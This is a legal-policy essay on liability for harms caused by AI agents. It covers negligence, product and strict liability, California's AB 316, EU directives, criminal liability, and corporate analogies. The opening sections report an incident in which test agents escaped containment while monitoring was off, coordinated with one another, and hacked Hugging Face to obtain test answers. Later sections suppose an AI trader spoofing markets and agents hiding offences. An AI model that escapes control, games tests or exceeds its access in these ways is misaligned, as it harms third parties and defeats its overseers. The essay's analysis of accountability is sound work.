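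Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had done it during an internal test of their hacking ability. OpenAI had meant to keep the models off the internet, but they got online and broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* reports that METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 700 agents took part over six days.

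OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, says the company's agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data. OpenAI describes "dangerous actions that no human directed" and concedes that the incident "should never have occurred". The company did not know about the breach until a week after it happened, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

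OpenAI has therefore accepted that its models were the cause and its safeguards inadequate, but that doesn't mean it accepts that it owes Hugging Face money. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI for $100 million, which he wanted in computing power rather than cash, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. OpenAI helped with the investigation and gave Hugging Face's security staff special access to its models, but neither of its statements mentions a payment.

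Delangue said on 31 July that he did not want to sue. *Hugging Face Doesn’t Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million* (Novak, 2026) quotes him as saying that a "tiny startup" did not necessarily have the legal resources or the will. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit, sued OpenAI on 29 September. It wants a court order against further unauthorised access but no damages, according to *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on 16 November. He wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). Even if both cases succeed, Hugging Face may still have to bear its own costs.

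### What a claimant has to prove

A company in Hugging Face's position could try four kinds of claim. They differ mainly in whether anyone has to have been at fault.

| Claim | What the claimant must prove | Is fault required? |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The defendant owed a duty of care and broke it, causing harm of a foreseeable kind | Yes |
| Vicarious liability | The defendant's employee committed a wrong in the course of the job | Usually the employee's, but not the employer's |
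| Product liability | A defect in the defendant's product caused injury or damage | Not for a strict claim |
| Strict liability for dangerous activities | The defendant carried on an unusually dangerous activity, and the danger led to the harm | No |

### What OpenAI should have foreseen

Under California's negligence rule, as summarised in a California Legislature analysis, people are responsible for injuries they cause through "want of ordinary care or skill". The test is what a careful person would have foreseen, so a developer cannot avoid liability by showing that it never thought about the danger. The claimant also does not have to show that anyone could have predicted the exact events. A laboratory that tests AI agents' hacking ability can foresee that they might hack an outsider, even if it can't guess which one. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that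 Bonta considers the attack "entirely foreseeable".

OpenAI's own account supports him. In late May its staff saw an agent leaving messages for other agents and reaching the internet without permission, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand what this meant. OpenAI had also switched off safeguards it uses in its public products, and the software that monitors its models' reasoning was not running on these tests.

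A claimant must also show that proper care would have prevented the harm. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI improved that monitoring with hindsight after the incident, which weakens the statement as evidence. Hugging Face would have to show that the tools available in July would have been good enough to prevent the breach.

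OpenAI could answer that it had tested its barriers, and that the agents got past them through flaws nobody knew about. Its spokesperson also told Boone that every major AI laboratory had identified the same challenge. That statement helps OpenAI's defense because common practice is evidence of what ordinary care requires, but it also hurts because a danger the whole industry knows about is foreseeable. An American appeals court held in 1932 that tugboat owners were careless not to carry radios, even though most of their competitors didn't either.

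The harder problem for Hugging Face may be the kind of loss it suffered. Courts generally do not award negligence damages for financial losses unless they result from an injury or from damage to the claimant's property. Staff time spent investigating a break-in looks like a loss that courts would not compensate. The company in the office-supplies example has a better argument because the agent destroyed its data, but courts disagree about whether data counts as property for this purpose.

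Nobody at OpenAI controlled the agents once they had escaped, but there is good evidence that somebody should have foreseen the danger. That is enough to defeat the first premise in negligence law. The premise would be more convincing if a developer had monitored its agents, followed up every warning and still been surprised.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

California has passed a law aimed at defendants who rely on the responsibility gap. *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which Governor Newsom approved in October 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. It created *Civil Code section 1714.46*, under which a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the claimant may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

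The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted". It removes a defence without changing what the claimant has to prove. A defendant can still offer evidence about causation and foreseeability and, according to ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws, about the fault of others. A developer can therefore make much the same argument as the banned defence by saying that nobody could have foreseen what its agent did. Courts will have to decide when evidence that the behaviour was unforeseeable becomes the banned defence.

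In the office-supplies case, neither the firm nor the developer could blame the agent, but the firm might say the developer sold an agent that breaks into networks, and the developer might say the firm ignored the developer's instructions. If both were careless, California law would generally let the owner of the servers collect the whole repair bill from either of them, which helps if the small firm has no money.

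LASST's lawsuit shows the limits of AB 316. LASST accuses OpenAI of breaking California's anti-hacking law and, in a complaint quoted by Constantin, claims that OpenAI "is responsible for the conduct of its agents". The access should be easy to attribute to OpenAI. In the Perplexity case, the Ninth Circuit ruled that an AI shopping assistant was a tool and treated the tool's user as the one accessing Amazon. Here OpenAI was both developer and user. But the anti-hacking law punishes people who "knowingly" access a computer without permission, and OpenAI learned of the intrusion a week late. AB 316 bars a defence, but that does not establish that OpenAI had the required knowledge.

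AB 316 also refers to harm "to the plaintiff", and the agents did not hack LASST. LASST says it had to divert staff and money to deal with the incident. LASST may have standing, because in 2023 the California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association under the unfair competition law that LASST is using. But the harm to LASST is much less direct than the harm to Hugging Face.

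### The employer's liability

An employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer took every precaution and forbade the act. This rule is centuries old and contradicts Matthias's second premise. It does not cover AI agents, though, because it applies only when an employee has committed a wrong. Software is not a legal person and owes no duties, so it cannot commit a wrong.

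The rule does make OpenAI answer for its human staff. If an engineer carelessly restarted the tests without monitoring, Hugging Face would not have to show that senior managers knew about it.

A court or legislature could extend the rule to AI agents by asking whether an act would be wrongful if an employee had done it. That would stop companies from reducing their liability by replacing staff with software. This standard would be easy to apply to the intrusion, because an employee who broke into another company's servers to cheat on a test would clearly have acted wrongfully. It would be harder to apply to tasks that no human does in a comparable way, such as checking millions of transactions a minute.

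Employers are not usually liable for what employees do purely for their own ends. Most of OpenAI's agents were trying to pass the test OpenAI had set, which is close enough to doing their job that this limit would not apply. By OpenAI's account, however, some stopped working on their own tasks and began gathering access and information for the group. A defence lawyer would probably compare them to a delivery driver who takes the van on a private trip, but the comparison is weak because an agent has no private life and the group formed during OpenAI's own tests.

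### When a chatbot is a product

Product liability is the clearest way around the responsibility gap, because a manufacturer can be liable for a defect even if it was careful. American courts developed the rule for physical goods, and software companies have often argued that it doesn't cover them because they provide a service or publish ideas. The leading ruling on chatbots came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit Megan Garcia filed in Florida after her 14-year-old son, who had become deeply attached to one of the company's chatbots, died by suicide in 2024.

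In May 2025 the trial judge, Anne Conway, allowed most of Garcia's claims to continue. She treated the company's app as a product for claims about its design, such as a failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas or expression in its conversations. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. Character Technologies and Google, another defendant, agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court has reviewed her early ruling.

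Conway's distinction is workable for age checks but harder to apply to a chatbot's answers. If a chatbot encourages a user to self-harm, the user's family can accurately describe the problem as either a badly designed system or harmful words. Mark Walters, the radio host in the earlier defamation case, would have had trouble presenting ChatGPT's accusation as a design defect, because the injury came from its meaning.

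State governments are now testing the same theory. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026, and two of the suit's ten counts are for product liability. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* calls these the most consequential part of the case. By November, according to Boone, at least eight states were suing OpenAI over ChatGPT, alleging among other things that it gave dangerous medical advice and coached people to kill themselves or others. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* predicts that other states will adapt Kentucky's arguments to their own consumer protection and privacy laws.

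Those laws can be easier to use because a state does not always have to prove that a particular person was injured. But the civil penalties generally go to the state, so victims who want compensation usually have to bring their own claims. They have reason to plead negligence and product liability together. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), for example, alleges defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence. If the court decides that ChatGPT is not a product, the negligence claims can continue.

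None of this helps Hugging Face much. Product liability covers goods that a company puts on the market, and the model mainly responsible for the intrusion was an internal prototype that escaped from the laboratory. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says OpenAI "released" an experimental model, but OpenAI says it never intended to release the model to the public.

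### Europe's new rules on defective software

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly treats software and AI systems as products. Each member state has to put the new rules into its own law, and they are due to apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The 1985 rules continue to govern earlier products.

A claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but the directive makes this easier. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. The court must also presume a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely, if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. These rules matter for AI systems because the developer may be the only one who can find out why a system did what it did.

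The directive also covers the kind of learning machines Matthias described. A court assessing whether a product is defective must consider its ability to keep learning after its release, and according to the preamble, a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour. Foresight still matters, though, because a manufacturer can escape liability if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. A developer might argue that nobody yet knows how to find every dangerous tendency in a large model. Whether that argument succeeds should depend on whether anyone could have discovered the particular defect. Member states may also exclude the defence for some products.

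Only human beings can claim under the directive. It covers death, injury and damage to property, except property used only for professional purposes. It also covers loss of data, unless the data is used even partly for professional purposes. Neither Hugging Face nor the company with the wiped servers could claim under the directive, so they would need to prove fault under national law.

The European Commission's AI Liability Directive, proposed in 2022, would have helped with such claims by letting courts presume, under certain conditions, that a defendant's proven fault had caused an AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Consumers in Europe will therefore have a fairly strong claim against developers, while businesses will still depend on 27 national legal systems.

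### Paying without fault or defect

American courts impose strict liability for a few activities, such as blasting with explosives, that remain very dangerous even when everyone involved takes care. Deliberately testing whether AI agents can hack is unusual enough to be considered, but courts normally require a serious risk of physical harm, and the agents took only data. Evidence from Hugging Face that proper monitoring would have stopped the agents would also support a negligence claim but weaken this one, because it would suggest that care could make the tests safe.

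Legislation could fill this gap, though none of the three proposals described here is law. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress with one Republican backer, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed a narrower AI Agent Accountability Act, which would make companies liable when their agents hack into other people's systems. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026).

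Under a rule like the SAFE AI Act's, a developer could not escape liability by saying it never meant its model to do harm. The best argument for such a rule is that it covers accidents that happen despite reasonable care, for which negligence law leaves the victim to pay. The developer chose to run the system and profits from it, while the victim may never have heard of it. Developers would also have to consider whether a risky test was worth running, not just whether they had taken the usual precautions.

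The main objection to a strict rule is that the developer may not be the one who could have prevented the harm. If the office-supplies firm had disabled the agent's safety features before the agent wiped the servers, it would be unfair to make the developer pay for all the damage. The rule would need to let the developer recover a share from the firm. It would be harder on a developer that gives its model away for anyone to modify, because that developer could not supervise the users or charge them for the risk. These objections have little force for internal tests like OpenAI's, because the same company built the model, set the task and chose the safeguards.

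### An agent with no identifiable owner

All these rules require a defendant who can be identified. For five days in July, Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it but not whose agent it was. It found out because OpenAI traced the activity and came forward. In the opinion piece *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, Lopez (2026), the founder of the AI Rights Institute, points out that California knew whom to sue because the agents belonged to OpenAI.

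Lopez contrasts this with Lucy, a hypothetical agent that copies itself to a rented server and pays its bills from a cryptocurrency wallet that only it controls. Nobody has documented such a system, but Lopez sees no technical obstacle to one. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026), by three Harvard scholars, sorts AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether anyone can be held accountable for them, using categories from medieval English law on animals. It compares a dangerous system with an owner to a pit bull, which the law controls through the owner, and one without an owner to a wolf.

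The Hugging Face intrusion, which Farrar presents as one version of the wolf problem, fits the other category better, because OpenAI lost control of its agents but remained identifiable and able to pay. Even with Lucy, someone would have trained the model and someone would have launched the agent. A person who carelessly launches a dangerous agent does not escape liability by losing track of it. In most cases the difficulty will be finding that person or getting money from them.

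Registration would help find them. On 10 November the Linux Foundation, which supports shared software projects, launched the Agent Name Service. Lopez compares it to the domain names and security certificates that let people check who runs a website. Shops and banks could refuse to deal with agents that had no registered owner. But an agent that breaks into a network will not present its registration. Requiring companies that rent out servers to identify their customers would be more useful, since Lucy has to run somewhere. An agent with a stolen identity could still pass that check.

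Identifying an AI system's owner does little for the victim if the owner can't pay. Compulsory insurance, like that for cars, would provide someone who can. The European Parliament suggested it for robots in 2017, along with a compensation fund for uninsured damage and a public register. Insurers could also charge careless owners more, but they would find it hard to set premiums for AI agents. Car accidents are mostly independent, whereas a flaw in one popular model could cause thousands of losses on the same day.

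When an AI system has no owner and no insurance, only a fund can compensate the people it harms. In Britain, the Motor Insurers' Bureau has long compensated people injured by uninsured or untraced drivers, funded by a levy on motor insurers. AI developers could finance a similar fund. The EU's revised product liability directive already allows member states to use compensation schemes, preferably not funded by public money, when no one is liable for a defective product or the liable company is insolvent.

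The victim of an untraced hacker may not know whether the attacker was an AI agent or a person, whereas someone hit by an untraced driver can at least show that a car was involved. Hugging Face, an AI company, could tell from the evidence on its systems, but a dentist's office probably couldn't. If the fund paid for every hack by an unknown attacker, AI developers would be compensating the victims of human criminals. If it required proof that an AI agent was responsible, many of the people it was meant for would get nothing.

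A flat levy would also charge careful developers as much as careless ones. The fund could instead set each company's levy by how often investigators trace harm to its models. It should also be able to reclaim what it paid from the person who launched the agent, if that person is later identified.

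## Whether an AI system can be guilty or punished

A compensation fund would pay victims whether or not anyone deserved punishment. Punishment is a matter for criminal law, and most crimes require both a forbidden act (*actus reus*) and a guilty mind (*mens rea*). Someone who walks off with a stranger's umbrella, thinking it is their own, has done the act that theft requires but is not guilty of theft.

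The Model Penal Code, an influential template for American criminal law, ranks four kinds of guilty mind. A person can cause harm on purpose, knowingly (practically certain of the result), recklessly (aware of a substantial and unjustified risk) or negligently (unaware of a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed). A few offences, mostly minor ones, require no guilty mind.

An AI system's output can easily look like a forbidden act. *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (Abbott and Sarch, 2019) describes the Random Darknet Shopper, an art project in which a program spent $100 in bitcoin each week at an online market. It bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport, and in 2015 Swiss police seized the program and its purchases. A human who bought the same things in the United States could face prosecution. But the program chose its purchases at random, so it is hard to find any intention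 to buy drugs.

Criminal law requires a voluntary act, which excludes reflexes and sleepwalking. On one common account, only movements guided by conscious thought are voluntary, so it is unclear whether an AI system can meet this requirement. A legislature could waive it for software fairly easily, but the requirement of a guilty mind is a bigger obstacle.

### An AI trader that manipulates a price

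Suppose an investment fund sets up an AI trader to make as much money as it can from wheat futures. The AI trader places large buy orders. Other traders see the orders, expect the price to rise and bid more. The AI trader sells at the higher price and cancels its orders. American law calls this spoofing, and forbids placing an order with the intent to cancel it before anyone accepts it. Traders legally cancel orders all the time, so the crime depends on the intent.

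In *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (2010), the legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy proposed three models for such cases. The first, perpetration via another, treats the AI system as an innocent instrument, like a five-year-old whom an adult sends to deliver drugs. Under this model, if the fund's manager set up the trader to spoof, the manager is guilty, not the trader.

The natural-probable-consequence model would apply if the manager did not plan any spoofing but should have foreseen it. The manager may only have been careless, for example by ignoring a test in which the AI trader cancelled a suspicious number of orders. Spoofing requires intent, so prosecutors would need a separate offence of negligence. *AI Systems and Criminal Liability* identifies the requirements of predictability and well-defined standards of care as major obstacles to convicting people of negligence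 over AI. Both would be obstacles here, because the manager could say that nobody has settled how to test an AI trader.

The manager may instead have been using the trader for another crime, such as trading on a stolen crop report, when the trader started spoofing. Hallevy would then hold the manager liable for the spoofing too, if it was a foreseeable result of the original plan.

The direct liability model makes the trader itself guilty. Hallevy sees no reason to spare an AI system that meets every requirement of an offence. A court would therefore have to find intent in software. Abbott and Sarch suggest using the philosopher Michael Bratman's account, in which intending a result involves steering one's conduct towards it and adjusting when things go wrong. Investigators could check whether the trader cancelled its orders whenever someone was about to accept them, and whether it placed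 larger ones when the price failed to move. The trader's final goal of profit would not rule out intent, since someone who kills a relative for an inheritance still intends the killing.

This test seems workable for spoofing, because the evidence is in the trading records. It is harder to show that the AI trader was culpable. Abbott and Sarch define criminal culpability as showing too little regard for interests that the law protects. They think an AI system could meet this definition if it was programmed to be able to take account of the law and people's interests but acted inconsistently with them. A system with no information about market rules would then not be culpable, so a developer could protect its trader from prosecution by leaving that information out.

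### Judging the people who use the software

*The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) starts from the view that current AI programs have no intentions in the human sense, so people could use AI to escape liability that depends on intention. Ayres and Balkin propose that the law should presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. They would hold the people who design, maintain and deploy it to an objective standard, usually reasonable care, even where the law would require a human wrongdoer to have acted knowingly or on purpose.

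In the wheat case, a court would ask whether a reasonable fund would have tested the trader for spoofing or limited how many orders it could cancel, so nobody would have to examine the trader's intentions.

Ayres and Balkin argue that the law examines people's actual states of mind mainly to protect their freedom, and that software has no such freedom to protect. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, the US Supreme Court required prosecutors to prove that a man accused of making online threats had some awareness that his messages were threatening, because fear of prosecution might otherwise stop people from saying lawful things.

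But the fund's manager does, and the manager might go to prison. Convicting someone of a crime of intent for being careless would remove the protection that *Counterman* upheld. The proposal is more convincing for the two areas that Ayres and Balkin work through, defamation and copyright, where the usual remedy is money. It would also suit an order making the fund repay its profits. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) are more selective and offer a set of factors for deciding when the law should treat AI conduct as intentional for a particular purpose.

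### The case for convicting an AI system

Abbott, who represented Stephen Thaler in his copyright and patent cases, and Sarch, a legal philosopher, focus on what they call Hard AI Crimes. These are acts that would be criminal if a human did them, but for which no identifiable person is criminally to blame. In their example, a program that buys supplies for Harvard students orders radioactive material because of what it learned from online discussions of engineering projects, and students die. The programmers and the university had taken reasonable care and could not have foreseen this. No one would be guilty under either of Hallevy's first two models.

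Abbott and Sarch argue that convicting the program could still do some good. Destroying it would cost its owner money, which might encourage other developers to be more careful. A public condemnation might also comfort the victims' families.

One objection to convicting an AI system is that a program cannot have a guilty mind. Courts already convict companies by attributing an employee's state of mind to the company, but in a Hard AI Crime there may be no guilty human whose state of mind a court could use. A legislature could instead create offences for AI systems that require no guilty mind. Offences of this kind are unfair when applied to humans because they condemn innocent people. Abbott and Sarch think the unfairness largely disappears when the defendant is software with no feelings or welfare. They concede, though, that convictions without guilt could weaken the message a criminal conviction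 is supposed to send.

Another objection is that investigators will always find a guilty human if they look hard enough. Abbott and Sarch reply that this would require criminalizing momentary lapses and tiny mistakes, and letting the police search companies for them. Their reply is a good reason to accept that some harms have no human culprit, but it does not show that the law needs a nonhuman one.

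In the end they reject punishing AI. Courts would need a new legal fiction about software's state of mind, and the system would need some form of legal personality, even if it had only duties. They worry that AI systems would then gradually acquire rights, as American companies have. They would rather create offences for people who fail to design, test or monitor AI systems responsibly. Each system would also have a "Responsible Person". For a commercial product, this would normally be the manufacturer or supplier. For other systems, it would be the owner, or the developer if there was no owner, or the user if there was neither. A Responsible Person who neglected the duty to supervise the system would commit a crime.

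This seems the better approach, although it would leave the Harvard deaths unpunished if the Responsible Person had been careful. It would be more useful after something like the Hugging Face intrusion, which OpenAI says no human directed. Prosecutors could ask whether anyone had neglected a duty to monitor the tests, without having to prove that a human intended a break-in.

### Deletion, retraining and fines

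If a court convicted the AI trader anyway, it could order the fund to delete the trader. This would deter the fund if the trader was expensive to build, but not if the fund could download another copy the next day. Deletion could also destroy evidence of how the spoofing began.

It is doubtful that deleting an AI system counts as retribution. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart held that punishment must involve "pain or other consequences normally considered unpleasant". Abbott and Sarch note that some philosophers think things can go badly for a plant, even though it feels nothing, because it has natural functions that can fail. Software has functions too, so deleting it might set back its interests in this limited sense. But scrapping a car would then also set back the car's interests, and few people would call that punishment.

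Retraining is a more promising way to prevent further spoofing, provided someone tests whether it worked. It is much like repairing a faulty product, and a regulator could order it without a conviction. Developers could also design AI agents to obey the law from the start, as *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes.

A fine would have to come from the fund, because the AI trader owns nothing. If spoofing earns the fund $1 million and regulators catch one scheme in five, the fund can expect to lose money only if the fine exceeds $5 million. That calculation is the same whether the court convicts the trader or the fund. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025), a study of responses to AI harms, found that many of the fines, prosecutions and bans that authorities imposed targeted corporations.

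If an AI system had money of its own, a fine might influence it directly, as it would the insider dealer Kurki imagines. *How to Count AIs* (2026) likewise argues that penalties can work on software that feels no fear or pain. Abbott and Sarch thought in 2019 that AI systems were unlikely to respond to punishment, but an agent built on a language model can now read about a fine and take it into account when planning. It may respond, however, by hiding the offence better.

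All three sanctions could express society's disapproval, but convicting the trader might suggest that the software was to blame and the fund was not. Fining the fund for failing to supervise its trader would express that disapproval more clearly.

### What people want to punish

Lima, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, surveyed 3,315 US residents recruited online. Each person read about an offence in medicine or war committed by an AI program, a robot or a human. On a scale from 0 to 3, people wanted an average punishment of 1.42 for the machines and 2.41 for the humans.

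The people asked about machines also answered questions about what punishment would achieve, on a scale from -2 to 2:

| Question | Average answer |
|---|---|
| Would punishment achieve retribution? | -0.89 |
| Would it deter the machine from future offences? | -0.75 |
| Could the machine learn from its wrongdoing? | 0.55 |
| Should the machine be allowed to own assets? | -0.96 |

Many participants therefore wanted to punish machines although they doubted it would work, and did not want machines to have the money to pay a fine. A smaller survey of 244 people, chosen to match the US population, gave similar results. This evidence predates the release of ChatGPT and concerns short invented stories. Participants may have meant something like retraining when they asked for punishment, which would make their answers less contradictory.

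In *Till I can get my satisfaction*, Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025) reviewed the research and found very little on whether the public wants to punish AI. They describe one experiment in which people gave up some of their own reward to reduce the reward of a computer that had cheated them. The participants later recognised that money meant nothing to the computer.

Two newer studies measured blame, though people who blame an AI system may not want to punish it. In the first experiment reported in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 participants blamed an AI system more than its human user. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in invented compensation cases, such as one over a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice. About 36 per cent assigned part of the fault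 to the AI system itself.

### The retribution gap

In 2016 the philosopher John Danaher described a "retribution gap". People who are harmed look for a culprit who deserves to suffer for it. When a robot causes the harm, the robot is not a fit target for retribution, and the people behind it may not have done anything bad enough to deserve punishment. The victims then want retribution, but no one is a proper target for it. Compensation does not close the gap, because a victim can be paid in full and still want someone to suffer.

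Danaher feared that people would blame scapegoats, and the mock-juror experiment gives this fear some support. After the jurors had divided the fault, Nguyen and colleagues told them that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault. The jurors then had to divide the fault again among the victim, the user and the company that deployed the system. In 27 to 73 per cent of the responses that had blamed the AI, depending on how the researchers calculated it, jurors moved some of that blame to the victim or the user. These were civil cases, and the user may have deserved some of the blame, but a victim assigned more of the fault can lose compensation.

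Lima and colleagues summarise two replies to Danaher. Kraaijeveld argues that people can control their desire for retribution. Sætra argues that a conflict between public feeling and the law is dangerous only if it destabilises institutions, and that people who choose to deploy systems they do not understand are responsible for the results. Sætra's second point fits the fund that deployed an untested trader in the wheat market. It is less persuasive for the Harvard program, whose makers had taken reasonable care.

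The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that future robots could deserve blame even if they could not feel pain. If engineers built a robot that could recognise moral considerations and respond to criticism, blaming the robot could improve its behaviour. But this would not satisfy a victim who wanted it to suffer.

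## Corporations: how an artificial person is held to account

Courts order companies to pay damages every day and sometimes convict them of crimes, even though a company has no body to imprison and no feelings to hurt. People who want legal personhood for AI systems often cite companies as proof that a legal person need not be human. How well the comparison holds depends on whether the methods the law uses to make companies pay and obey would also work on software.

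### Three theories of the company

Lawyers have explained the legal personhood of companies in three main ways. On one view, a company is a creation of the state and has only the powers the state grants it. On another, it is the sum of its members, and "the company" is shorthand for them. On the third, it is a real group agent, because its board can reach decisions that no director would have made alone.

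Each theory seems to have implications for a company's rights. If the state creates companies, it should be free to restrict them. If a company is only its members, it should have their rights, and they should pay its debts. If it is a real agent, it might deserve blame.

In *The Historic Background of Corporate Legal Personality* (1926), the American philosopher John Dewey argued that none of the theories settles these questions, because people had used each of them to reach opposite results. Some treated trade unions as real persons to make them pay damages. Others treated unions as collections of workers, which made collective bargaining harder but could also protect union property from claims. American judges called companies artificial but still gave them the rights of natural persons.

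Dewey concluded that "person" in law "signifies what law makes it signify". He proposed asking what difference it makes to give something rights and duties. Trees would behave the same with or without them, but people and companies change how they act when they have them. An AI agent that takes fines into account when it plans would be more like a company, while a program that follows a fixed script would be more like a tree. But the fact that a duty could affect the agent doesn't show that the law should place the duty on the agent rather than its owner.

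Dewey's argument is less complete on blame. In a footnote, he set aside the traditional link between guilt and having a will, because the subject would need its own paper. Someone who thinks that only a being with a will can deserve punishment could accept his argument about property and contracts and still object to convicting a company.

### Separate assets, limited liability and human officers

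Suppose Ana and Ben each put $50,000 into a company that runs a bakery. The money now belongs to the company, which uses it to buy ovens. If Ana fails to repay a personal loan, her lender can take her shares but cannot seize the ovens. The bakery's own suppliers have first claim on the ovens.

In *The Essential Role of Organizational Law* (2000), Hansmann and Kraakman argue that this protection of a company's assets from its owners' creditors is the one essential thing company law provides. Ana could hardly arrange it by contract, because she would need the agreement of everyone who ever lent her money. According to *Organizational Law as Commitment Device* (2017), the theory has "achieved unrivaled supremacy among business law scholars". The theory also fits Pollman's account in *Corporate Personhood and Limited Sovereignty* that companies became popular in nineteenth-century America partly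 because they locked in investors' money and could outlive their founders.

Limited liability, conversely, protects the owners from the company's creditors. If the bakery fails owing $300,000, Ana and Ben each lose their $50,000 but keep their homes. The leading English case is *Salomon v. Salomon* (1897). Aron Salomon, a London boot manufacturer, had sold his business to a company in which he held 20,001 of the 20,007 shares, and his wife and five children held one each. When the company failed, its liquidator argued that it was only Salomon under another name and that he should pay its debts. The House of Lords held that the company was a separate person, so Salomon did not have to pay. He had also lent the company part of the purchase price, and that loan ranked ahead of its debts to ordinary suppliers.

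Finally, the company needs people to act for it. Its directors decide what it does, and its officers and employees sign contracts, run the ovens and drive the van. The law attributes much of what they do at work to the company. Hansmann and Kraakman say a firm needs both managers who can commit it to contracts and a pool of assets to back its promises. They consider threats of punishment or disgrace a poor substitute for assets, particularly when a firm has many shareholders and they change often.

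Their theory is mainly about people who choose to deal with the company. A bank can inspect the bakery's accounts, charge more interest or make Ana guarantee the loan personally. A cyclist hit by the bakery's van had no chance to take precautions like these. The difference also matters for AI systems, because the owner of the servers that the office-supplies agent wiped had never agreed to deal with the agent or the firm that used it.

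### Directors, investors and prosecutors

Directors must take reasonable care and put the company's interests ahead of their own. They generally owe these duties to the company, not to the people it harms. Since directors are unlikely to make the company sue them, shareholders can sue on its behalf in what American lawyers call a derivative suit. In Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, directors can be liable if they make no honest attempt to monitor a serious risk.

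Abbott Laboratories, a health-care company, faced such a suit after its 2022 recall of powdered infant formula made at its factory in Sturgis, Michigan. Bloomberg (2026) reported that the company's leaders settled the suit by agreeing to invest $40 million over five years in the factory's operations, food safety or quality assurance. The investment may make the formula safer, but it does not compensate any family.

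Companies that sell shares to the public must also disclose their finances and main risks. If they mislead investors, the investors can sue. Gibson Dunn's *Securities Litigation 2025 Year-End Update* (2026) cites a count of 207 federal securities cases filed in 2025. Abbott Laboratories agreed to pay $88.5 million to settle allegations that it had misrepresented how serious the recall was. These suits give companies a reason to be honest about dangerous products, but the money goes to people who bought shares. It also comes from the company, so its current shareholders bear much of the cost. The families of about 2,000 infants had to bring their own claims over a different risk, that formula for premature babies could cause a deadly bowel disease. Abbott said it would pay $670 million to settle those claims.

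A company can itself be convicted of a crime. In 1909 the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the New York Central railroad, whose assistant traffic manager had paid illegal rebates to a sugar refiner. The trial court had fined the railroad $108,000 and the manager $6,000. The railroad objected that its fine would punish innocent shareholders. The Court replied that companies carried on most of the country's business, and that giving them immunity from prosecution would remove the only effective way to control illegal rebates.

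American federal courts developed from this case the rule that a company is guilty if an employee commits a crime in the course of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. The shareholders' objection has some force, since they had no part in the crime, but they would have shared in the profits from it, and limited liability caps their losses.

A company may treat a fine as a business cost, so some American statutes also allow prosecutors to charge senior officers personally. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a food retailer with about 36,000 employees, when inspectors found rodents in its Baltimore warehouse. He said he had delegated the problem. In 1975 the Supreme Court upheld his conviction because he had the authority to prevent the violation and failed to do so. Prosecutors did not have to prove that he intended it.

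Park's fine was only $250. But after a salmonella outbreak in 2010, a judge sentenced two executives of an egg producer to three months in jail each under the same statute, and an appeals court upheld the sentences in 2016. The rule applies mainly to food, drugs and a few other dangerous products. Abbott and Sarch's proposal for a "Responsible Person" for each AI system would work similarly.

### When the company has too little money

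This works badly for victims if the company that harmed them has almost no assets. Suppose the developer of the office-supplies agent sets up a subsidiary, a company that it owns, to operate the agent. The developer gives the subsidiary $20,000 and collects its profits each month as dividends. The agent then wipes the stranger's servers, which cost $400,000 to repair. The stranger can sue the subsidiary and win, but will recover at most $20,000.

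The arrangement also weakens the incentive to take care. Suppose a safety test would cost $50,000 and would remove a one-in-four chance of the $400,000 loss. The expected loss without the test is $100,000, so a company liable for the full loss would run the test. The subsidiary can lose only $20,000, so its expected loss is $5,000, and it saves money by skipping the test.

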